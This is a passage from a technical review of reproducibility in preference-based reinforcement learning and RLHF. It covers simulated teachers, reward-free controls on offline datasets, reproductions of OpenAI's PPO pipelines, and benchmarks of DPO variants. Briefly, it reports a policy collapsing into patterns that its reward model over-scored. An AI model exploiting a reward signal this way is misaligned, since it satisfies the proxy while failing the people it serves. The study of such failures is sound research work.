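| Equal | calls it a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | uses γ = 0.9, so late steps count more |

The values matter as much as the formula. In a clip of 50 steps, the Myopic teacher gives the first step less than 1% of the weight of the last. The Stoc teacher's reliability depends on the scale of the reward. It picks the clip with the higher total reward 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and almost always if the difference is 10. The same teacher can therefore make many mistakes on one task and almost none on another.

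Lee and colleagues found that both methods often did badly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers, which sometimes give wrong answers. But even these simulated teachers base their preferences only on the true reward, and the Mistake teacher is as likely to err on an obvious question as on a hard one. People also can't see everything the reward measures, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques, which aren't visible in a video, from the robots' rewards. On Ant, the four-legged robot, human feedback gave better results than simulated feedback, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

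### Later tests of the shared code

Researchers still build on this code. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes its PEBBLE baseline from the B-Pref repository, and *PRIMT* (2025) uses PEBBLE as the framework for every method it compares. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the B-Pref teachers to judge one clip at a time.

Sharing a framework removes many accidental differences between methods, but papers can still run the PEBBLE baseline with different settings. In *SENIOR* (2025), PEBBLE compares clips of 50 steps and picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. In *PRIMT*, the clips have 100 steps and the code picks pairs by disagreement within the ensemble. *SENIOR* also runs two later methods, RUNE and MRN, with PEBBLE's basic settings but with disagreement-based queries, so its comparison of these methods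 with PEBBLE mixes the effect of the method with that of the query rule.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested PEBBLE with higher error rates and other kinds of errors on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. When the experimenters flipped answers uniformly at random, the return on the Hammer task fell from 2,478 with 10% errors to 437 with 30%. With one kind of error that depended on what the clips showed, the return was still 1,214 at 30%. Testing with a teacher that errs uniformly can therefore mislead researchers about how well a method copes with realistic mistakes. On another task, Sweep Into, the return with 10% uniform errors was 850 with a standard deviation of 934, which is too variable to support any ranking.

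*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) reran the official code for CPL, a newer method, without changes and with four seeds. The results closely matched the published ones on every Meta-World task tested except Plate-Slide.

A learned reward was harder to reuse in a new setting. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used RoboReward, a published reward model for robots (not trained by the methods above), to train policies in Meta-World. None of the policies learned anything useful, although RoboReward's developers had reported success. The only deliberate change was to normalise the rewards, and removing the normalisation didn't help. The more likely cause is that RoboReward had been trained on real robots rather than simulated ones. McKinney and colleagues had warned of such failures.

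Direct comparisons of human and simulated teachers are rarer. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) cites an earlier study that found high rates of disagreement between the two. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller effect on the final policies, with an average score of 78.6 for simulated teachers and 75.5 for people. On one Walker2d dataset, however, the score was 108.1 for simulated teachers and 90.8 for people. Two tasks have the same simulated score and spread, 57.6 ± 5.4, which looks like a copying error.

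### Does the dataset need a reward at all?

That last comparison used offline learning, in which the reward model labels a fixed dataset of old rollouts and the policy learns from the labelled data. D4RL is the best-known collection of such datasets. Researchers hide its true rewards, learn new ones from preference comparisons, and check whether the policy does well.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, asked whether this test measures reward learning. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained as usual. To measure the damage, they calculated

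(true − best uninformative) / (true − worst uninformative),

where "true" is the return after training on the true reward, and the uninformative results come from the zero reward, the average reward and a random policy. They counted a negative value as zero. With an algorithm called AWR and three seeds, only five of 17 datasets reached their threshold of 20%.

Their later results show how this affects learned rewards. The table below puts both sets of results on one scale, where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The reward is learned from simulated preferences, with queries chosen by disagreement.

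| Dataset | Average reward everywhere | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 13 | 94 |
| Maze2D-Medium | −16 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 80 | 114 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 97 | 103 |
| Hopper-medium | 104 | 94 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 108 | 98 |

A score of 94 on Hopper-medium is no evidence of reward learning, because an agent trained on a reward with no information scored 104 there. The same score in the first maze is strong evidence, because the maze data record a ball rolling to random places and the agent needs a reward to learn where to go. In a small trial on the second maze, human comparisons led to a return of 122.6, against 134.6 with the true reward and about 30 with the average reward. This is good evidence that people's answers can provide the information the agent needs, though only six people took part.

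Some of the other results are partly due to a weak algorithm. On HalfCheetah with the true reward, AWR scored 4,096 from mediocre data but only 468 from expert data. When an algorithm does this badly with the true reward, we learn little about the dataset if it does no worse with a constant reward.

### Why wrong rewards can work

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect on a much larger scale. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks, using ten seeds. They used the true reward and three wrong ones, which were all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, agents trained on the wrong rewards did well, and in a few cases they did better than agents trained on the true reward.

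They attribute this to the combination of the algorithm and the data. An offline agent can't try actions that the dataset doesn't cover, so most offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they treat unknown outcomes as bad. In the Hopper data, a rollout stops when the robot falls. Because the data don't show what comes next, a pessimistic agent avoids falling, whatever the reward. Longer rollouts in these datasets also tend to have higher returns, so an agent that merely stays within the data for as long as possible ends up hopping well. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy if the reward is right or the data have this helpful bias.

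On HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, wrong rewards did no better than imitation of the data in most cases. This fits the results of Shin and colleagues, who show that AWR with zero reward becomes behavioural cloning. On HalfCheetah-medium, imitation alone performs nearly as well as AWR with the true reward. A constant reward can thus succeed because it encourages survival or because the algorithm imitates the data, and removing early endings rules out only the survival explanation.

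When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards for Hopper and Walker2d, they deleted from the data the final steps before a fall, so those runs differed from the true-reward runs in more than the reward. They checked the effect of this deletion separately.

### Running the control

These findings imply a simple control for any claim that a learned reward works: run the same pipeline again with constant and random rewards. The data, algorithm, seeds and treatment of episode endings should stay the same. The algorithm matters because the two most pessimistic ones in the study by Li and colleagues coped well with wrong rewards, while another, CQL, mostly failed with them on Walker2d. A useful summary is the share of the available improvement that the learned reward achieves:

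(learned − best uninformative) / (true − best uninformative).

In the first maze, this is (94 − 13) / (100 − 13), or about 93%. On HalfCheetah-medium the denominator is only 3 points, too small to measure with three seeds, and on Hopper-medium it is negative, so datasets like these can't show whether a reward model has learned anything.

Some researchers now check whether agents can do well on a dataset even when the rewards are wrong. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested its new Meta-World datasets with zero, random and reversed rewards before using them. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chose the same group's datasets because agents can't learn the tasks from them with random or constant rewards. But the 2026 comparison of human and simulated teachers included Hopper and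 Walker2d data from D4RL. On its Hopper dataset, agents trained on human labels scored 109.3 and those trained on simulated labels scored 105.7. These scores may be close only because the labels hardly mattered.

Online methods need a similar check, because an agent that has practised varied movements, as PEBBLE's does, might earn some return without learning anything from the comparisons. This check is easy to run in B-Pref, where setting β = 0 with no ties or skipped questions makes the teacher answer every question at random. None of B-Pref's six standard teachers uses that setting.

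## What did it take to reproduce OpenAI's early RLHF results?

In a simulator, an outside team can compare returns, but OpenAI's early language model work left learning curves, human judgements and code that few people could still run. Shengyi Huang led two open reproductions of this work. The first, from 2023, matched the learning curves of lm-human-preferences, the 2019 code of Ziegler and colleagues. The second, from 2024, reproduced the main trend in OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. TRL's PPO code now follows the second reproduction, including a length limit that came from the Reddit summaries.

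### Matching the 2019 learning curves

Ziegler and colleagues had trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra describe their reproduction of that work in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). They first had to get the original code running. It needed TensorFlow 1, which doesn't work on newer GPUs, and it ran out of memory on smaller ones. It ran only on a machine with eight 32 GB GPUs, which Amazon alone offered, for about $31 an hour. Part of OpenAI's data was missing or corrupted, so they used similar public datasets instead.

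They then wrote new code in PyTorch and got nearly identical learning curves on both style tasks. This was a stricter test than rerunning OpenAI's code, but easier than working from a paper alone, because they could look up every choice in that code. They list 20 details and cover the optimiser in a separate section, so OpenAI's paper would probably not have been enough by itself.

They did not try to reproduce the summarisation half of the 2019 paper. One training run took almost four days, or about $3,000 at that price. The reward went up, but the model overfitted, and they struggled to get it to copy whole sentences from the text, the "smart copier" behaviour that Ziegler and colleagues had reported. A single run with partly different data is weak evidence against the original result.

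### What the 2019 code does

OpenAI's 2019 code treats each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response as a separate action, so PPO needs a reward and a value estimate for every token. The code applies the KL penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score only at the last one. Much of the list compiled by Huang, Liu and von Werra concerns the bookkeeping this requires.

Prompts differ in length, so the code adds padding tokens to short ones to fit them into rectangular batches. The model also receives each token's position. If a prompt has one real token followed by two padding tokens, counting from zero would put the first token of the response at position 3. OpenAI's code skips the padding and puts it at position 1. In Hugging Face's *transformers* library, programmers have to supply these corrected positions when they compute probabilities, but not when they generate text,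 because the generation function makes the correction itself. When Huang, Liu and von Werra also supplied them to the generation function, generation collapsed.

For the style tasks, the code always generates 24 tokens, even if the model produces its end-of-sequence token earlier. It then looks for a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 and cuts the response there. If it finds none, it replaces the reward model's score with −1.

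The effect of that −1 depends on another detail, reward normalisation. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward, so the code scores a sample of the pretrained model's responses and picks a gain g and a bias b so that g · r + b, where r is the raw score, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the raw scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, then g = 0.5 and b = −1.5. A response without a full stop therefore scores one standard deviation below the pretrained model's average. Without normalisation, −1 could be a harsh penalty, or it could be better than most scores if those were around −5.

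PPO's updates depend on advantages, which estimate how much better an action turned out than expected. In each minibatch, the code "whitens" the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It rescales the rewards the same way but then adds their mean back. By default, PyTorch divides by n − 1 when it computes a variance, while TensorFlow divides by n. For nine evenly spaced rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, the lowest becomes 0.05 in TensorFlow and 0.14 in PyTorch. The difference is negligible in a batch of thousands of tokens.

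The strength of the KL penalty, β, adapts during training. It starts at 0.15, and after each batch the code compares the measured KL divergence with a target of 6:

β ← β · (1 + clip(KL/6 − 1, −0.2, 0.2) · n / 10,000),

where n is the number of episodes in the batch. If the divergence is 9, the relative error of 0.5 is above the limit and counts as 0.2, so a batch of 500 episodes raises β by 1%. Two runs that both start at 0.15 can end with quite different penalties.

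The last detail concerns the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely when set below 1. OpenAI's code applies the same temperature again when it computes the probabilities of the tokens it has sampled. Without this step, PPO would use probabilities from a slightly different policy than the one that generated the response. In an informal test, leaving it out made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and performance deteriorate. Most of the other details on the list are reported without such a test.

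### Two versions of Adam

One discrepancy came from the frameworks. Both codebases used the Adam optimiser, but TensorFlow 1 and PyTorch implement it differently, so nobody could have found the discrepancy by reading OpenAI's code alone.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of the squared gradient, v. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so at step t Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. (These two constants have nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If m̂ and v̂ are the corrected averages and α is the learning rate, PyTorch moves the weight by

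α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. TensorFlow 1 adds ε to the square root of v before the correction. In the same notation, its step is

α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε / √(1 − β₂ᵗ)).

With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the effective constant at step 1 is 1/√0.001 ≈ 31.6 times PyTorch's. The ratio falls to about 10 at step 10, 3.2 at step 100 and 1.3 at step 1,000. Huang, Liu and von Werra describe the same relationship in reverse, with a PyTorch constant that starts much smaller and grows.

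A larger constant makes the steps smaller, but only for weights whose gradients are small. At the first step, m̂ is simply the gradient and √v̂ is its absolute value, so one can calculate the step size directly. Here it is as a multiple of the learning rate:

| Gradient | TensorFlow 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ | PyTorch, ε = 10⁻⁵ | PyTorch, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

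To measure the effect in practice, Huang, Liu and von Werra saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code. They used them to train the new code with each version of Adam and compared the policies after two epochs:

| | OpenAI's code | New code, PyTorch's Adam | New code, TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the old policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
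| Share of probability ratios that PPO clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the KL divergence was about six times as large and PPO clipped 4.4 times as often. Replacing only the optimiser removed almost all of the difference, which is strong evidence that the optimiser caused it.

In full training runs, the smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version. With GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's Adam made training less stable, causing spikes in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 with one seed, almost three times the target. The post doesn't report how much worse the final model was.

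### Scaling up on Reddit summaries

The second reproduction, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), covered the summarisation task from OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020). That task used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues chose it because short summaries are quick to generate and much easier to judge than, say, 800 lines of code.

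Huang and colleagues trained openly available Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size. They first fine-tuned each model on 116,722 posts with human-written summaries. They then trained the reward models on 92,858 of OpenAI's published comparisons and ran PPO for a million episodes. They used a learning rate of 0.000003 throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate separately for each stage. To evaluate the results, they used GPT-3.5 to choose between each model's summary and the human-written one, presented in random order.

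Larger models did better at every stage. The reward models' accuracy on unseen comparisons rose with size from 62.8% to 66.9% and then 68.9%, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released, but this is less impressive given that they were two and five times as large. Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's scaling trend with new code and different base models, but not its numbers.

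The choice of judge complicates even the trend across model sizes, because OpenAI relied on people and the reproduction used GPT-3.5. The 1B reward model agreed with OpenAI's labelers 63% of the time but with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, while the larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73% and 77% of comparisons. A policy that scores well on the 1B reward model would therefore tend to do poorly when GPT-3.5 is the judge, which may account for part of the improvement from 1B to 2.8B.

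Length also complicated the results, because PPO produced longer summaries and longer summaries won more often. Huang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing summaries of similar relative length, and PPO still beat plain fine-tuning at every length.

Two of the 1B runs failed even though they scored higher on the training objective than the other runs, even with the KL penalty included. Their KL divergence rose to about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. One of the two policies had started running words together without spaces.

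### Which details did they test?

The paper lists 25 details, several of which simply describe the data or the setup. The evidence behind them varies a lot:

| Evidence | Details |
|---|---|
| Trained with and without it | reward whitening |
| Measured, or compared with an alternative | padding on the left or right; a separate reward model or the one implicit in DPO |
| Explained but not tested | no dropout; separate padding token; cutting long posts by paragraph; starting the value network from the reward model; penalty for a missing EOS; advantage whitening |

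Reward whitening led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but for summaries of equal length, the models performed about the same with or without it. Switching the side of the padding changed the 6.9B model's average reward by only 0.0005. DPO's implicit reward had lower validation accuracy than a separate reward model at all three model sizes.

Some of the untested details hardly need an experiment. With dropout on, the same token would get different probabilities during generation and training, so PPO's ratio would differ from 1 before the policy had changed. The reason for a separate padding token is similarly clear. Many programmers reuse the EOS token as padding, but the training code ignores padding, so the model then gets no training signal for stopping.

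There is weaker evidence that OpenAI penalised summaries with no EOS, which Huang and colleagues call the "EOS trick". They suspect that OpenAI did this in 2020, but they inferred it from the 2019 code and the behaviour of OpenAI's released model. They recommend giving these summaries a score of −1 because the reward model has no valid score for them. The model learns only from its score at the EOS, and its scores at other tokens are meaningless and almost always negative. In one example, the scores run from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the EOS.

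Although OpenAI's 2020 code is public, accounts of how it works differ. According to the 2023 post, it stops generating at the EOS token, while according to the 2024 paper, it continues to 48 tokens and discards everything after the EOS. The reward model receives the same summary either way, so the difference should mostly affect computing time.

### The trlX attempt

An earlier attempt to reproduce the same OpenAI paper used CarperAI's trlX and the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Weights & Biases' tutorial *Implementing RLHF*, published soon after ChatGPT's release, lists just two "gotchas" in the PPO stage: reward normalisation and the KL penalty.

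The tutorial's code differs from Huang and colleagues' code in several ways that the "gotchas" don't cover. It reuses the EOS token as padding, and it starts the value network from the fine-tuned language model instead of the reward model. It normalises rewards by subtracting the score of the human summary of the same post, whereas Huang and colleagues subtract one average for the whole dataset.

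The reward model's loss differs most between the tutorial and its code. The tutorial describes the usual Bradley–Terry loss on one score per summary, but the code computes that loss at every token from the point where the two summaries diverge to the end of the longer one, and then averages. As a result, the reward model also learns to score unfinished summaries.

It is hard to tell whether this attempt succeeded. The tutorial reports that ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the human summary, was lower after PPO than before. OpenAI had seen the same pattern. Optimising for human preferences could well lower ROUGE, but so could a PPO run that damaged the model. The tutorial has no win rates to separate the two explanations, but it includes sample summaries that readers can judge for themselves.

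### A broader test of PPO's parts

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested more of PPO's details than either reproduction. They worked with a 7B model, mostly on Chinese data they had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. With plain PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The policy had collapsed into fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Since the reward couldn't reveal this, they tracked response length, KL divergence and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token.

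By these measures, dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no difference, although Engstrom and colleagues had found it useful for simulated robots. Normalising and clipping the rewards kept training stable for a while, as did clipping the advantages tightly. Long runs required a direct constraint on the policy. An entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable outputs, could provide one, but it was very sensitive to its settings, so Zheng and colleagues recommend the KL penalty.

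They call the KL penalty critical, whereas Anthropic had earlier reported that it had no significant effect. The two findings may be compatible, because Anthropic used a penalty weight of 0.001 and they used 0.05.

Zheng and colleagues' final recipe, PPO-max, combines the settings that looked best. In human evaluations of the English models, it beat the fine-tuned starting model by 62% to 5% on harmlessness and 44% to 30% on helpfulness, with the remaining comparisons tied. These results support the recipe as a whole but don't show which parts were necessary. The evidence for each part comes from training curves, and the researchers warn that stable training doesn't guarantee better answers.

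They also found that a reward model trained for 200 steps had almost the same accuracy as one trained for 1,000, but starting PPO from the 200-step model gave unsatisfactory results. Matthew Rahtz had run into the same problem on much smaller tasks.

### What entered TRL and later recipes

TRL's early PPO code largely followed the structure in the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, according to an old version of its documentation, Hugging Face's *Trainer*. The current page, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, names the 2024 reproduction as the basis instead, and many of the defaults match it: a KL penalty of 0.05, a temperature of 0.7, a learning rate of 0.000003 and no reward whitening.

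During PPO training, TRL samples responses of at most 53 tokens by default. OpenAI had limited its Reddit summaries to 48 tokens, and the longest of them is 53 tokens long with Pythia's tokenizer. The finished model can still write longer responses, but anyone who trains a chat assistant with TRL's PPO and keeps this default will train it only on responses of a few sentences, with longer ones cut off.

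Hugging Face's TRL library implements the EOS trick differently from Huang and colleagues. Hugging Face recommends the trick but leaves it off by default, and TRL subtracts a penalty from an unfinished summary's score instead of replacing the score. If the summary scores 4.5 and the penalty is 1, TRL lowers the score to 3.5, while Huang and colleagues' version sets it to −1. In TRL, the reward model's score for an unfinished summary can therefore still influence training, even though the model never learned to score such summaries.

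Adam's constant ε also changed, from the 10⁻⁵ that Huang and colleagues used to TRL's default of 10⁻⁸. The smaller value moves early training further from OpenAI's TensorFlow code, with full-sized steps even where gradients are tiny (see the last column of the first Adam table). The 2024 list of 25 details doesn't mention the Adam difference. In TRL's own check at 1B, which apparently used this default, GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The default's effect on larger models is unknown.

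*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the Allen Institute's open models, adopts five details from Huang's work, including disabled dropout, advantage whitening and the EOS penalty. It sets the penalty to −10 and the reward for a correct answer to 10. TRL's PPO code has since moved to the experimental part of the library.

### A default that failed on long answers

In the 2024 reproduction, as in OpenAI's work, the value network starts as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues didn't test this choice, and those who did got different results. Zheng and colleagues found that starting from the reward model or the fine-tuned model gave similar results, and that training the value network before PPO made learning more stable. In *Tulu 3*, starting from a reward model worked best on school math problems.

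The usual PPO settings were harmful on harder problems. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance used them to train a model to solve competition mathematics with long written reasoning. Soon after training began, the model's answers got shorter and its performance fell.

They trace this to two inherited choices. The first is using a copy of the reward model to estimate value. The reward model gives low scores to unfinished text, as in the example that rises from −4.87 to 0.65, so every additional token looks like an improvement. PPO adds up the improvements that follow each token, so the early tokens get the largest advantages, and the policy learns to favour short responses.

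The second is λ, a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how far PPO passes a reward back to earlier tokens. A token k steps before the end gets λᵏ of the final reward. With the standard λ of 0.95, the first token of a 53-token summary gets 0.95⁵² ≈ 7%. In a 1,000-token response, the first token's share is about 10⁻²², so the value network learns almost nothing about the early tokens from the final reward.

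Yuan and colleagues first trained the value network on responses from a fixed policy, and set λ to 1 for the value network while keeping it at 0.95 for the policy. The score on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and both changes were essential in their tests. *VAPO* (2025) also adopts both. In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert still presents the reward model as the conventional starting point for the value network, but notes that many setups now warm up the value network first.

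The older settings are still in use. The PPO baseline in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (November 2026), a paper on models that process images and text, has a λ of 0.95 and a value network that starts from the base model. TRL's PPO trainer has only one λ, also 0.95 by default, so its users can't apply Yuan and colleagues' second fix without changing the library's code.

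## Do newer preference methods beat DPO when the code is held fixed?

PPO needs a reward model, a value network and fresh responses from the policy throughout training, and many of the details that Huang and colleagues listed concern these parts. DPO needs none of these because it trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Researchers have since proposed dozens of changes to its loss function, usually in papers where the new version beats the original. When other people have compared the methods in a single codebase, few of the newer ones have clearly beaten DPO. But the study that covers the most variants has serious weaknesses, and its worst performer, SimPO, was probably run with unsuitable settings.

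### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the usual RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Every policy therefore implies a reward. Z(x) would be impossible to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

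−log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Each logarithm measures how much more likely training has made a response than it was under the reference policy. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Preferred, 20 tokens | Rejected, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −32 | −49 |
| Log-probability under the policy in training | −30 | −50 |
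| Change | +2 | −1 |
| Current log-probability per token | −1.5 | −1.25 |

With β = 0.1, the difference in implied reward is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.55. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was 0.69.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the preferred response had become less likely (−3) and the rejected one much less likely (−11), the loss would be lower still, at 0.37. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss doesn't control which ones. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme example with three possible responses, where the reference policy gives the third zero probability. A policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9 can minimise the DPO loss. PPO would not produce this policy, because its KL penalty rules out the third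 response.

The gap between DPO and PPO can be small. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13B models with both algorithms on each of five preference datasets, using the same starting model. PPO had the higher average over 11 benchmarks on every dataset, but the mean difference was only 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Changing the dataset had a much larger effect, with DPO's average ranging from 54.7 to 61.0.

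### What SimPO changes

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, point out that a model generates text from its own probabilities, without using a reference policy. They found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO had ranked correctly, the policy still gave the rejected response a higher probability per token. The example above is such a pair, since −1.25 is higher than −1.5.

Their loss uses the probability per token directly:

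−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. It differs from the DPO loss in three ways. There is no reference policy, which reduced running time by about 20% in their tests. Dividing by length stops a long response from scoring badly merely because it has more tokens. The margin γ asks the preferred response to win by a set amount. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the example gives 2 × (−1.5) − 2 × (−1.25) − 1 = −1.5 and a loss of 1.70, so SimPO treats as badly wrong a pair that DPO already has the right way round.

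Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods in one codebase, on four starting models. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. These are the win rates after an adjustment for the judge's liking for long answers:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8 | 32.1 |
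| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3 | 44.7 |

Of the seven other methods, only R-DPO, which adds a length term to DPO, beat DPO on this measure with any of the four models. Meng and colleagues say many variants showed no advantage over standard DPO, and they attribute earlier reports of gains partly to poorly tuned baselines.

The SimPO paper tuned every method, but SimPO had more chances to do well because it has an extra setting. The listed ranges allow 12 combinations of settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO. *Pre-DPO* (2025) narrowed this imbalance by trying seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1, instead of three.

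### Fifty-one algorithms in one framework

For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) built oxRL, a framework that implements 51 training algorithms with the same code for loading models, handling data and evaluation. Adding an algorithm only requires writing its loss function. Li tested eight of the algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, and 20 versions of DPO, including the original, at 1.5 billion parameters. The study took about 240 training runs and cost roughly $705 in computing.

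The training data came from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model answered the 7,473 training problems itself, and Li formed preference pairs from its answers. The test was accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. With five seeds per version (100 runs), DPO averaged 49.8%. These are the four versions whose differences from it had the lowest p-values:

| Version | Main change | Difference from DPO | p-value |
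|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | adds ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response, drops the reference | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | reweights the preferences | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| AlphaPO | uses another divergence, drops the reference | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | divides by length, adds a margin, drops the reference | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Li concludes that none of the variants significantly beat DPO and that SimPO was significantly worse.

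ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but it is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing 19 variants. If all 19 were exactly as good as DPO, each test would still have a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05/19 ≈ 0.0026, a fifth of ORPO's p-value.

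The correction makes false positives rare, but with five seeds it can also miss real gains. DPO's own runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and a variant that varied as much would need an observed lead of about 6 points to pass the threshold. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which can't be right if a lead of 4.1 points fails the test. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings rather than the chance of any false finding. The gains of both ORPO and DPOP would pass at a 10% limit, but neither would at 5%. The results therefore rule out a very large advantage for most variants, but not a useful one of 2 or 3 points.

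Li puts the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size. But the differences in Li's results range from −11.5 to +4.1.

### Did SimPO get a fair test?

Li says that each variant ran with its published default settings, and lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues, however, recommend a β between 2 and 2.5, and report that 10 worked better for one model.

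The β value of 0.1 is normal for DPO, but SimPO's loss uses β differently. DPO multiplies β by a difference summed over the whole response (3 in the example), while SimPO multiplies it by a difference per token (0.25), so SimPO needs a larger β for a similar effect. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found the best balance for DPO at β = 0.05, but recommends 1 to 1.5 for SimPO.

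The size of the margin also depends on β, because the preferred response's log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by γ/β. In the four setups of Meng and colleagues, this ratio was between 0.12 and 0.8, so an average token in the preferred response had to be 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely as one in the rejected response. With Li's settings the ratio is 5, and the token would have to be about 148 times as likely.

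In SimPO, each pair's gradient is proportional to σ(γ − β · gap), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' average log-probability per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, this weight falls from 0.73 to 0.05 as the gap grows from 0 to 2, so pairs the policy has learned soon have little effect on training. With Li's settings, the target is so distant that the weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.57 over the same range, and training keeps pushing the two responses apart. This could well explain SimPO's poor result at 1.5B, although nobody has rerun oxRL with the recommended settings.

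### The reversal at 7B

The same settings gave SimPO first place on the largest model. Supervised fine-tuning, the first row below, imitates GSM8K's own solutions instead of learning from preferences. The columns show accuracy in per cent:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
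| IPO (squared loss) | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO (single answers rated good or bad) | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
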